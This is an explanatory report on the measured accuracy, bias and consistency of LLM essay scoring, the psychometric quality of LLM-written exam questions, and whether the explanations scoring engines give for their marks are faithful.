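| Mathew and colleagues | 6 GPT and Llama models | 5,269 essays by pupils and English learners | 0.01–0.34 | Short, thin essays too high; good essays with small errors too low |
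| Corsi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 608 psychology assignments | 0.28–0.61 | Weak work too high, strong work too low; 1 to 4 marks too low on average |
| Kay and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | 50 bioscience essays | Not given; single essays differed by −24 to +21 marks | Weak essays too high, strong ones too low; usually too high on average |
| Kucia and colleagues | 5 Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS models | About 39,700 essays by pupils and English learners | 0.07–0.60 | Mostly too low, above all for grammar |

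All of these answers are essays or long assignments. Agreement can be far higher when a question has a clear solution, as in Uma and colleagues' primary-school mathematics. The claim "Our AI is as accurate as a human marker" therefore means little by itself. An accuracy statement has to include the model version, the type of answer, the students in the test, and the agreement between two human markers on the same answers.

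### Score compression and the misleading average

Most of the studies in the table found what researchers call score compression. The models give too many middling scores, so they mark weak work too high and strong work too low.

Kay and colleagues found an extreme case in which the models would be expected to add about 16 marks to an essay that a human marked at 50 and take about 13 from one marked at 80, leaving both at roughly 66. In the British system, that turns a lower second and a high First into the same upper second. Corsi and colleagues found a milder effect with newer models, which on average over-marked work below 50 by 11.6 marks and under-marked Firsts by 11.9, but were within two marks of the human average for work in the low 60s.

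Part of this would happen with any second marker. Only one academic marked each bioscience essay, and some of the top marks will have gone to good essays that were marked generously. A second marker would, on average, give those essays lower marks. But chance doesn't explain all of it. If two human markers spread their marks equally widely, the second gives, on average, a fraction of a mark more for each extra mark from the first, and that fraction equals the correlation between their marks. Published correlations for psychology range from 0.47 to 0.93. The three models gave only 0.25 to 0.30 of a mark more for each extra mark from the academic.

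One likely cause is that models and people treat length differently. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, human scores rose steeply with word count, while the models' scores rose much less. The typical model gave the shortest fifth of essays half a point too much and the longest fifth 0.8 points too little. Mathew and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they read the essays with the largest disagreements. Human raters gave very low scores to short essays that barely argued anything, while the models often gave some credit for answering the question. In well-developed essays, human raters overlooked spelling slips and the models did not.

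It isn't obvious that human raters are right to favor longer essays. A longer essay usually has a fuller argument, but a tired rater may also reward length itself. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to set cut-off points for a formula that counted only words. The formula reached a QWK of 0.69, higher than any of the open-weight models scoring without such calibration. Agreement with human scores therefore partly reflects the raters' preference for length.

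Simple remedies do little. Corsi and colleagues told the models that LLMs tend to bunch marks in the middle and asked them to resist it, which improved none of them and made Claude less accurate. Averaging the three models' marks didn't remove the problem either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent, so the models can agree on a mark and all be wrong. Rangel and Davalos did reach 0.76, a human level, by combining three models' scores with essay length and fitting the result to 100 human-scored essays. However, this method explicitly rewards longer essays, which pupils would soon work out.

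A student who sees only a single agreement figure can miss all this. The 100 essays below have roughly the same mix of human scores as Rangel and Davalos's sample, but the engine's scores are invented.

| Human score | Essays | Engine gives 2 | Engine gives 3 | Engine gives 4 | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 27 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 81% |
| 3 | 37 | 4 | 30 | 3 | 81% |
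| 4 | 21 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 76% |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

This engine agrees closely with the human scores overall, but it gives no essay a 1, 5 or 6. It matches the human score exactly on 68 essays and comes within one point on 99. Its average score is 2.92, compared with 2.93 for the humans, and its QWK is 0.80, higher than the QWK between two human raters on the real essays. All seven of the best writers get a 4, so a school that reserves its advanced class for pupils with a 5 or 6 would admit no one. The eight weakest writers all get a 2, so a teacher who uses a score of 1 to decide who needs extra help would miss all of them.

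These failures barely affect the average because only 15 of the 100 essays are at the extremes, and each of those scores is off by only one or two points. The real models in Rangel and Davalos's test were not much better at the ends of the scale. The typical model matched the human score on 3% of the essays that humans had rated 5 or 6, and on 8% of those rated 1. A student hoping for a top mark needs to know the percentage of correct scores at each level of the scale, and how many answers were used to calculate it.

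### Bias between groups

Suppose an engine gives native English speakers an average of 3.4 and English learners an average of 2.6. That gap doesn't show bias, because the learners' essays may have been weaker by the rubric's standards, and equal averages wouldn't prove that the scoring was fair either.

Comparing the engine's average error for each group seems like the natural next step, but score compression can spoil this comparison too. In this invented example, each group wrote 100 essays:

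| | English learners | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Essays with a human score of 2 | 80 essays; engine average 2.4 | 20 essays; engine average 2.6 |
| Essays with a human score of 4 | 20 essays; engine average 3.4 | 80 essays; engine average 3.6 |
| Human average, all essays | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Engine average, all essays | 2.6 | 3.4 |

When a learner's essay and a native speaker's essay have the same human score, the engine scores the learner's 0.2 lower. On average, though, it scores learners 0.2 higher than the human raters did and native speakers 0.2 lower. Learners come out ahead on average only because more of their essays are at the bottom of the scale, where compression raises everyone's score. Testing for bias therefore requires comparing answers of equal quality from different groups. Human scores are usually used to measure quality, so the test misses any bias the engine shares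 with the human raters.

*Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), a study from Monash University, examined one way such bias could arise. The researchers asked GPT-4o to infer the writer's gender and first language from each of more than 25,000 argumentative essays, then compared its success with its scoring errors. GPT-4o could infer these traits to some extent, particularly first language. Its scoring error for non-native speakers was larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

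The finding doesn't establish that the model identifies foreign writers and scores them accordingly. The essays that most clearly reveal a writer's first language also have the most unusual phrasing, which alone could make the score inaccurate. A larger error also doesn't necessarily mean a lower score. But the result does undercut the common reassurance that removing names from essays hides the writers' identities from the engine.

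Kucia and colleagues tested LLM scoring on 6,482 essays by English learners. Their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar about a full point below the human raters on a five-point scale, but scored cohesion, or how well the text hangs together, only 0.12 points below. The collection has no essays by native speakers for comparison, so the model may score everyone's grammar too low. Learners would still lose the most points, since they make more grammatical mistakes.

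This sort of error is at least easy to find. For most combinations of model, prompt and criterion on the learners' essays, Kucia and colleagues needed only five human-scored essays to show that the model was consistently too harsh, a check that a language teacher could do in an afternoon. Smaller biases take far more essays to detect. For the same model's overall scores on school essays, with the full rubric in the prompt, it took between 515 and 1,460.

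Another approach is to vary the style of an answer, as *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did with mathematics, programming and essay answers, using a Llama model and Qwen 2.5 72B. Style made little difference in mathematics, where the models gave nearly everyone close to full marks. But they consistently scored essays with informal language or non-native phrasing below the human mark. Informal English isn't a dialect, so this is only indirect evidence of how the models would score dialects such as African American English. Whether the lower score is unfair also depends on the rubric, since an English exam may legitimately reward formal writing but a history exam usually shouldn't.

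Corsi and colleagues' data support the same conclusion, though less clearly. They measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as sentence complexity and vocabulary range. Human marks were reliably associated with five of these features, and the models' averaged marks with twenty. Averaging could explain part of the difference, because it reduces random noise and so strengthens such associations. The difference also largely disappeared at Nottingham.

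Scoring engines may also give higher scores to text that a language model wrote. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, a 2026 study of Estonian exams, a GPT-based grader gave students' essays an average of 18.2 points out of 27 and twenty essays by GPT-4.1 an average of 26.95. All but one of the GPT-4.1 essays received full marks. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) found a gap in the same direction in Korean. Three readers gave essays by four language models an average of 72 out of 100 and students' essays an average of 53, but the study used only six essays from each source.

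These are again raw gaps, and the machine-written essays may actually have met the criteria better. In *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?*, Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026) came closer to a fair comparison. They tested FelloFish and Edaira, two commercial tools that German schools can use for feedback and grading, on simulated student texts. They revised the texts following the tools' advice, sometimes copying the suggested wording and sometimes making an equivalent change in other words. The copied wording sometimes got the higher rating, according to Mühlhoff's English summary, *New Article* (2026). A student who understood the advice and applied it in their own words could therefore get a lower rating than one who pasted in the tool's wording.

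A programme can say something useful about fairness only if it publishes the average scoring error for each group, comparing answers that received the same human score, and names the groups it hasn't tested.

### Changes of run, prompt and version

An LLM's scores can vary between runs because the model often chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Corsi and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the output as repeatable as possible, and had each model mark 165 assignments five times. Even so, between 1% and 13% of the assignments, depending on the model, did not get the same degree class all five times.

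Kay and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT website, as a student or lecturer would. Over five runs on 15 essays, the overall mark typically had a standard deviation of only 1.5 to 2 marks. Marks for single criteria varied more, with standard deviations of up to about 5. The overall mark was steadier because variations in the seven criteria partly cancelled out. A student who decides to work on organisation after getting 58 for it might have got 63 on another run.

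The German tools varied far more. Mühlhoff (2026) reports in *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* that scores for identical texts under unchanged criteria differed by up to 24 percentage points with FelloFish and 35 with Edaira. These are the worst cases from a test with simulated texts, so teachers can't infer from them how much scores usually vary. They do show that buying a finished product, instead of prompting a model oneself, doesn't guarantee a stable grade.

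The way essays are given to an LLM can change its marks. Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same rubric in two ways, in one case entering the essays one after another in a single chat. GPT-5.1's average mark went from 3.6 below the human average to 7.3 above it. This difference of about 11 marks is wider than a degree class, and a lecturer could cause it unknowingly by pasting a whole cohort's essays into one chat. Kay and colleagues could only guess at the reason.

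Prompt wording has effects of a similar size. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, a June 2026 conference paper by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, tested all three models with 27 prompts each on 153 of the psychology assignments. The prompts differed in how much of the rubric they contained, whether they described the usual spread of marks, and how they told the model to arrive at its mark. At one university, the best combination of model and prompt put 74% of assignments in the right degree class and the worst put 48%. At all three universities, the worst combination was less accurate than giving every student the average mark. The gap between best and worst is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked them from 81 combinations using the same small set of essays on which they measured accuracy.

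No prompt was best for every model or university. GPT-5.4 was the least sensitive to the prompt, with a typical error of 8.8 to 9.5 marks, while Gemini 3 Flash's ranged from 8.6 to 11.9. In the fuller study, Corsi and colleagues found that including the university's full rubric made Gemini less accurate and did not improve the other two models. For Claude and Gemini, they chose the prompts with the smallest overall errors, and neither contained a rubric. These findings make it harder to explain a score by referring to the rubric.

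Kucia and colleagues found that the effect of giving an LLM the full rubric depends on the task. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric raised agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), from 0.53 to 0.60 when the model gave school essays one overall score, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 when the model scored learners' essays on six separate criteria. A university could therefore have to choose between the more accurate prompt and one that lets it truthfully tell students that the AI applied the published criteria. If marks are supposed to reflect those criteria, it should use the full rubric and accept slightly lower accuracy.

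Newer versions aren't reliably better. In Rangel and Davalos's test, QWK fell from 0.60 with GLM-5.2 to 0.50 with GLM-5.3, and from 0.50 to 0.39 with MiniMax's newer model. Kimi's update raised it slightly, from 0.43 to 0.49. A new version can also give higher or lower marks overall. In Kay and colleagues' study, when the models were given only the rubric and the essay, ChatGPT-4o averaged about one mark above the human markers and GPT-5.1 averaged nearly four below. Two cohorts with equally good essays could therefore get different marks because the supplier had updated the model between them.

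An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the set-up that produced it. A disclosure would have to give the model version, the date of its last test with the current prompt, and how much the score changes when the engine rescores the same answer.

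## Measured quality of LLM-written questions

Even perfectly accurate scoring can't fix a bad question. If a multiple-choice question has the wrong option marked as correct, pupils who understood the topic lose the point, and comparing machine scores with human ones won't show the error. Test developers therefore check each question separately, using the answers of people who took it.

### Judging a question from its answers

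The simplest measure is difficulty, which testers often express as the share of people who answer correctly, so a high figure means an easy question. Discrimination is how well a question separates stronger from weaker test takers. Ahmed, Kerr and O’Malley (2025), in *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, calculated it by ranking students on the whole test and subtracting the share correct in the bottom 27% from the share correct in the top 27%. In an invented class of 30 pupils, each of those groups has eight members:

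| | Top 8 correct | Middle 14 correct | Bottom 8 correct | Difficulty (share correct) | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18/30 = 0.60 | 7/8 − 2/8 = 0.63 |
| Question B | 8 | 14 | 7 | 29/30 = 0.97 | 8/8 − 7/8 = 0.13 |
| Question C | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12/30 = 0.40 | 2/8 − 4/8 = −0.25 |

Question A works well. Question B is too easy to distinguish stronger pupils from weaker ones, though it may suit a teacher who only wants to check that the class did the reading. Question C needs attention because weaker pupils did better on it. Its answer key may be wrong, or stronger pupils may have noticed a second defensible answer. Ahmed and colleagues accept a discrimination index above 0.2 for practice tests but normally want more than 0.3 in an exam that counts.

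Larger trials often fit a curve to the answers instead, which makes it possible to compare people who took different questions:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is a person's ability, with 0 as the average and 1 as one standard deviation above it. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of answering correctly, so a higher *b* means a harder question. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply the chance of answering correctly rises with ability.

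A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when equally able people from different groups do unequally well on it. As with biased scoring, a raw gap between groups is weak evidence of DIF. But suppose that, among pupils who score 14 out of 20 on the whole test, 70% of the boys and 50% of the girls get one question right. Then something about that question favours boys. It may be an irrelevant detail, such as a story about football, or a topic that belongs in the test but that the boys know better.

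### Trials with real test takers

In the most thorough comparison, *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues (2025) gave 1,201 fourth-graders in Poland a mixture of 96 questions written by GPT-4o and 96 from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. About 300 pupils answered each question. The comparison was demanding for GPT-4o because the TIMSS questions had been through years of development, while the researchers removed duplicates and obvious errors from GPT-4o's questions but otherwise barely edited them.

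A third of the GPT-4o questions were far too easy or far too hard for the pupils. In mathematics they were more often too easy, and in science too hard. Four of the GPT-4o questions had negative discrimination, while none of the TIMSS questions did. Three of those four were among 32 that the researchers had picked because experienced teachers rated them highly. In science, these highly rated questions suited the pupils' level better than the other AI questions, but in mathematics they had more statistical problems. The batches were small, but the results suggest that teachers' approval can't replace trialling questions with pupils.

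*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for OpenAI's o3-mini at American colleges. The model wrote questions from each course's materials, judged them in response to a second prompt, and used those judgements in its next attempt. Once it had approved 20 questions, a final round of AI judging checked the answers and kept the ten hardest. These exams were taken by 1,208 students in 71 classes. Another 478 students in 20 statistics classes answered questions from an Advanced Placement (AP) exam, a standardised test that American pupils can take for college credit.

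The AI questions were easier than the AP questions and discriminated about as well. Based on the average values from the fitted curves, a student of average ability has about a 64% chance of answering a typical AI question correctly and a 40% chance with a typical AP question. The two sets covered different subjects and went to different students. A common pre-test helps put all the students on one scale, but it can't show how statistics questions written by o3-mini would have compared with the AP ones.

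Two trials with medical students used questions from GPT-4 or a chatbot based on it, and reached different conclusions. Ahmed and colleagues, at St Andrews, found no significant difference between 50 AI questions and 50 written by staff. In Australia, *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026) found that 25 questions from Microsoft Copilot were clearly worse at separating stronger from weaker students than 25 written by a paediatrician.

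The two sets of questions were prepared very differently. At St Andrews, the prompt contained a style guide and a specific learning outcome, and staff rejected or edited most of the drafts. The Australian prompt was a single sentence asking for questions on common paediatric topics. An examiner then selected questions for accuracy and breadth of content, and edited only spelling, grammar and the order of the options. This contrast is consistent with the idea that good preparation can make up for a weak draft, but a non-significant difference between two sets of 50 questions doesn't prove that the sets were equally good.

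| Trial | AI questions | Human questions | Test takers | Difficulty | Discrimination | DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muszyński and colleagues | 96, GPT-4o | 96 from TIMSS | 1,201 pupils | Far too easy or hard: 32 AI, 5 TIMSS | *a* below 0.5: 15 AI, 6 TIMSS | By gender: 2 AI, 2 TIMSS |
| Isley and colleagues | 10 per course, o3-mini | 24 from AP Statistics | 1,208 students (AI), 478 (AP) | 60% correct (AI), 39% (AP) | Average *a*: 1.3 (AI), 1.2 (AP) | Not tested |
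| Ahmed and colleagues | 50, GPT-4 | 50 | 142 students | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not tested |
| Knight and colleagues | 25, Copilot | 25 | 159 students | 66% correct (AI), 59% (human) | Average index: 0.19 (AI), 0.29 (human) | Not tested |

Other trials also mostly found the AI questions easier. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, 24 junior doctors got 78% of the AI questions right and 69% of the human ones, with no significant difference in discrimination. Ouazzani (2026), in *Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development*, found the same pattern in a field test for an international professional certificate. *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), which randomly swapped ChatGPT's questions with an instructor's, instead found ChatGPT's harder, with students getting 74% of them right compared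 with 83% of the instructor's.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) concludes that GPT-4o's questions can match human ones in quality, but the 17 questions in its exam had an average difficulty *b* of −4.31 and an average discrimination *a* of 0.75. Under the two-parameter logistic model, a student of average ability has a 96% chance of correctly answering a question with those values. A teacher could use such a test to identify students who are far behind, but would learn hardly anything about the rest of the class.

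There is little evidence on differential item functioning (DIF). In Poland, only four science questions showed DIF between boys and girls. Three about electrical conductivity favoured boys, and one about staying healthy favoured girls. The researchers would probably have missed smaller differences, because about 150 boys and 150 girls answered each question and the correction for running many tests was strict. They didn't test for DIF by first language, ethnicity or disability, and interviewers were told to leave out pupils who weren't native speakers. Ouazzani found that the difficulty gap between AI-assisted and traditional questions was similar across world regions, but this is an average over many questions, so individual questions could still disadvantage a region.

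Software might help to flag suspect wording earlier. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 questions written for American state tests. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose, like electricity in the Polish test. A flag is therefore only a reason for a person to reread the question.

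### Faults that experts find

The four trials in the table used models that have since been superseded. The best evidence on newer models is an expert review. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education*, had seven models write 60 questions each. Two clinicians rated the questions without knowing which model had written them. The answer key was wrong in 2% of questions from Claude-5, 5% from GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K3, 10% from Gemini-3.5, and 27% to 38% from the other three models. A key also counted as wrong if another option was equally defensible or the model's explanation didn't support it.

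Questions with several defensible answers are easy to miss because each option looks reasonable by itself. One of GPT-4o's questions for Polish pupils asked which process is essential for plant survival and offered photosynthesis, cellular respiration, transpiration and pollination. The intended answer was presumably photosynthesis, but the teachers considered all four correct.

Reviewers also disagree about good questions. Muszyński and colleagues asked five science teachers whether each multiple-choice question had exactly one correct answer. The teachers said yes for only 80% of the real TIMSS questions and for 83% to 91% of GPT-4o's questions. A fault rate for AI questions is therefore hard to interpret unless the same reviewers also judged human-written ones.

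Weak distractors (wrong answer options) are a more persistent problem than wrong answer keys. In Li and colleagues' review, the typical distractor rating was only 2 or 3 out of 5 for every model, including those with almost no wrong keys. A good distractor matches a mistake that students make. For 15 + 27, GPT-4o offered the options 32, 42, 52 and 62, and one teacher would have replaced the last two with 41 and 43, which are more likely mistakes. Distractors that fool nobody make a question easier, which may be one reason AI-written questions are often easy.

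Test results for distractors are mixed. In Knight and colleagues' trial, 47% of Copilot's distractors were each chosen by fewer than 5% of students, compared with 35% of the paediatrician's. Ouazzani also found fewer working distractors in AI-assisted questions. In the Polish trial, however, 23 TIMSS questions had a distractor that almost nobody chose, compared with 16 AI questions. That count left out questions that at least 85% of pupils answered correctly, so it missed any such distractors in the easiest AI questions.

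LLMs also tend to repeat themselves. About 10% of GPT-4o's questions for Poland were near-duplicates, and it repeatedly used electrical conductivity and rectangles of 8 by 5 centimetres. A test with many near-duplicates covers less of the subject than its length suggests. None of these expert reviews counted stereotyped content, so its frequency is harder to assess. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024) describes Duolingo's human review for bias but doesn't establish how often LLMs produce stereotypes.

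### Drafts rejected before use

Reviewers remove most of the worst drafts before students see them, so a trial usually measures only the questions that passed review. Two more projects counted the drafts that reviewers rejected. Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed questions for trainee pathologists in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*. *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration Support Feasible Development of Curriculum-Aligned Open-Access Board-Style Questions* covers an anatomy course.

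| Review | Drafts | Usable as written | Usable after edits | Rejected or in need of major revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 220 | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| Ould Ismail and colleagues | 260 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration* | 100 | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| Li and colleagues | 420 | 0.5% | 28% | 71% |

Li and colleagues used a strict scale, and the newest models did very poorly on it. A question counted as usable as written only if it scored 5 out of 5 for usability, and as usable after minor edits only if it scored 4. The reviewers at the other institutions were choosing material for their own teaching and could be more lenient. The percentages therefore reflect the reviewers' standards as well as the models' ability.

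Of the 66 pathology drafts that were discarded, 17 were too easy and 19 focused on the wrong thing for the trainees, while 7 had no correct answer among the options, so plain errors weren't the main reason for rejection. A general-purpose filter can't easily catch a question that is accurate but irrelevant to a particular course. LLM reviewers can also miss formal faults. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, experts found structurally inconsistent options in 8 of 85 questions, but the three models that reviewed the same questions rarely flagged any.

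A published quality figure should come with the number of drafts produced. "As good as human questions" describes the St Andrews questions that remained after staff had rejected 68 of 220 drafts and edited another 103. A teacher who pastes the same prompt into a chatbot and uses the output without review would also get the kinds of drafts that staff rejected or edited.

### Predicting difficulty without a trial

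Trials are slow and expensive, and they expose questions to people who might share them. A model that could predict how hard a question is for humans would be convenient.

An LLM that is good at a subject may still misjudge how hard a question is for students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) distinguishes between solving a problem and judging its difficulty, since a model that solves everything easily may not identify what makes an average learner stumble. Asking for a particular difficulty is unreliable for the same reason. When Muszyński and colleagues told GPT-4o to make its questions challenging, it produced more very hard questions but also more very easy ones. Isley and colleagues' prompt aimed for an average score of about 50%, but students averaged 60%, even though the procedure had kept only the ten hardest questions.

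A more promising method is to have models answer as students of different abilities, then fit the same kind of curve to their answers as in a human trial. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), this method separated mathematics questions that real students found easy from those they found hard with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.90, meaning that it correctly ordered a randomly chosen easy and hard question 77% to 90% of the time. Models that were weaker at mathematics often imitated struggling students better than stronger models did.

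Ranking easy questions against hard ones is less demanding than estimating difficulty precisely. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Park and colleagues used 65 language models as the students. When the models were given no examples, the difficulty estimates correlated at only 0.35 with difficulty for humans, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. Predicting discrimination, or how well a question separates strong students from weak ones, is a different problem because a hard question may not separate them. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) states its finding on this in its title.

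Simulated students are useful for removing questions that are obviously too easy or too hard before a human trial, but they aren't accurate enough to set a pass mark. If a class averages 75% on one untested AI quiz and 60% on the next, the teacher can't tell whether the pupils fell behind or the second quiz was harder. An untested quiz can still show what a pupil got wrong today, but it is a poor basis for comparing classes, tracking progress over a term or deciding who passes.

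### What teachers and students need to know

Teachers first need to know what source material the model was given. Without the course's own content, its questions may cover things the pupils haven't learned. Polish reviewers, for example, objected to the term "ecosystem", which they said pupils meet in grade 8. Staying close to the source can also be a problem. In *LLMs in the Classroom*, ChatGPT's questions resembled the textbook more than the instructor's did, which could reward pupils for remembering the textbook's wording.

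Students and educators also need to know who reviewed the questions and what that person checked. The most useful check is for a subject teacher to answer each question before looking at the answer key. If there was a trial, the supplier should report the number and age of the test takers, the share who answered each question correctly, how well each question distinguished stronger from weaker test takers (its discrimination), and how many drafts it rejected. It should also name the gaps in its evidence, such as groups for which nobody has tested differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when test takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly.

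If there was no trial, a teacher can treat the first use as one. Any question that the strongest pupils got wrong more often than the weakest is worth rechecking, and if the key is faulty, the teacher can drop the question and rescore the quiz. With 30 pupils this catches only glaring faults, because one pupil in the top or bottom group changes the discrimination index by 0.125. A single class is too small to test for DIF.

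Students need less of this detail, because discrimination figures won't help them answer or dispute a question. They need to know whether a qualified person checked the questions and the answer key, how to report a question that seems wrong, and whether everyone's score will change if the report is correct. For exams with lasting consequences, such as California's bar exam, which has included AI-written questions, they can also reasonably expect to know whether anyone tested the questions beforehand.

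When pupils ask a chatbot for practice questions, no one reviews the questions first. A wrong answer key may teach them something false, even though it won't lower their marks. The risk depends heavily on the model. In Li and colleagues' review, the key was wrong for 1 of 60 questions from the best model and 23 of 60 from the worst.

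## Whether the system's explanations and confidence ratings are accurate

An agreement figure summarizes thousands of scores, but the pupil who got 1 point out of 2 for the panda answer wants to know why, and a teacher with time to check only ten answers out of a hundred wants to know which ten to check. Many scoring engines now supply an explanation or a confidence rating with each score, but either can be wrong even when the score is right.

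### The main forms of explanation

The pupil wrote, "Pandas and koalas both just eat one plant. Pythons aren't like that." A local explanation of the score could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the pupil or teacher might see | How the system produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | "You gave the similarity but did not explain how pythons differ." | A language model writes it, often in the same output as the score |
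| Highlighted words | "one plant" and "aren't like that" in colour | Software estimates how strongly each word influenced the score |
| Feature contributions | Similarity +0.6, contrast −0.3 | Software divides the score among measured features |
| Link to the rubric or course material | The rubric's line on the contrast, or the article's paragraph on pythons | Software searches for the most relevant passage |

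*CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper released in November 2026, describes a grading system for a master's course in data mining that combines several of these. The system uses coloured highlights to show how strongly each word affected the probability of the predicted grade. This measure is never negative, so the colour doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the student.

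CHiLLER also writes feedback with links to lecture slides and transcripts. A separate model writes this feedback because the grading model's feedback was often unreliable or made up. Students can follow the links to check whether the lecture supports the feedback, but they can't use them to find out why an answer got its grade, because the model that wrote the feedback didn't set the grade.

### How SHAP divides up a score

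Feature contributions often come from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It borrows a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features of the essay and the payoff is the score:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out feature *i*. In the simplest version, *v(S)* is the score the engine gives when the features in *S* have the essay's real values and the rest have average values. The term in square brackets is how much feature *i* changes the score when it joins *S*. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is their average over every possible order of adding the features.

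Suppose an engine scores essays from 1 to 6 using only length and organisation, and gives one long, well-organised essay a 5:

| Features with the essay's real values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 |
| Length only | 3.4 |
| Organisation only | 3.8 |
| Both | 5.0 |

With two features there are two possible orders, so each has a weight of ½:

$$\phi_{\text{length}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(3.4-3.0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5.0-3.8) = 0.8$$

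$$\phi_{\text{organisation}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(3.8-3.0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5.0-3.4) = 1.2$$

The two contributions add up to 2.0, which is exactly the gap between this essay's score and the 3.0 for an average essay.

These numbers are right for this engine, but they are easy to misread. A student who sees "length +0.8" may think that any essay of this length gains 0.8 points. An essay with average organisation would gain only 0.4, because length and organisation add more together than separately, and SHAP splits that bonus equally between them. The contributions show that the engine rewarded length, but not whether it should have. With twenty features there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the contributions rather than calculating them exactly.

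### Why a convincing reason may not be the real one

A language model generates a rationale the same way it generates any other text, so the rationale may not reflect how the model reached the score. The essay scorer in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) writes the score first and then a rationale to justify it, so the rationale can't have affected the score. Asking for the reasons first is better in principle because the score can then depend on them, but there is no guarantee that it will.

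Suppose a scoring engine gives 1 point to almost any answer of ten to fifteen words. Its rationale for our pupil's score could still be that the answer doesn't explain how pythons differ, and a teacher would agree. The rationale is true and would justify the score, but it isn't faithful, because the engine scored the answer on its length. This harms another pupil who writes, "Pandas and koalas eat one plant each, pythons eat many different animals." That answer deserves 2 points but also gets 1, along with some plausible criticism.

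Separate scores for each criterion can be misleading in the same way. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined the internal activity of 25 small language models as they scored answers from a Taiwanese test of English. The researchers had another model spoil good answers on one criterion at a time, such as grammar, and recorded how the scoring model's internal activity differed between the good and spoiled versions. When a model scored an answer with spoiled grammar, adding the grammar difference to its internal activity raised the score, but adding the difference for another criterion, such as vocabulary, raised it almost as much. Across all criteria, the matching difference had an advantage of only about 2%.

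If a model like this reports "grammar 3, vocabulary 4", both numbers may come from one overall impression. Human raters have a similar weakness, called the halo effect. Huang and colleagues tested only models not trained to follow instructions, most of which agreed poorly with human scores. The finding may not apply to the much larger models used for scoring today.

### Tests of an explanation

One way to test a rationale is to change the text it refers to and score the answer again. If our pupil supposedly lost a point for not explaining how pythons differ, a teacher can add "Pythons eat many kinds of animals" and see whether the score rises to 2. The teacher should do this in a new chat, because the old score could influence the new one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes this test for other kinds of decision and concludes that models' claims about what would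 change their decisions are unreliable.

If a testing company lets a language model write explanations such as "You would have received 2 points if...", the kind suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it should first run the changed answer through the scoring engine to check that the score would be 2.

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested explanations by deleting text. Their models read transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and rated the quality of teachers' feedback from 1 to 7. For models trained on human ratings, the researchers used SHAP to pick the ten most influential sentences in each transcript. They asked prompted LLMs to name the ten sentences that most influenced their own ratings. They then removed these sentences one at a time and had the same model rate the transcript again.

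Removing all ten sentences lowered the average rating by 0.05 to 0.33 points for the trained models, and by 0.03 (Mistral Small) to 0.39 points (Qwen3 235B) for the LLMs. Removing random sentences of similar length changed the average by less than 0.1 points. SHAP and the LLMs typically had only one or two of their ten sentences in common.

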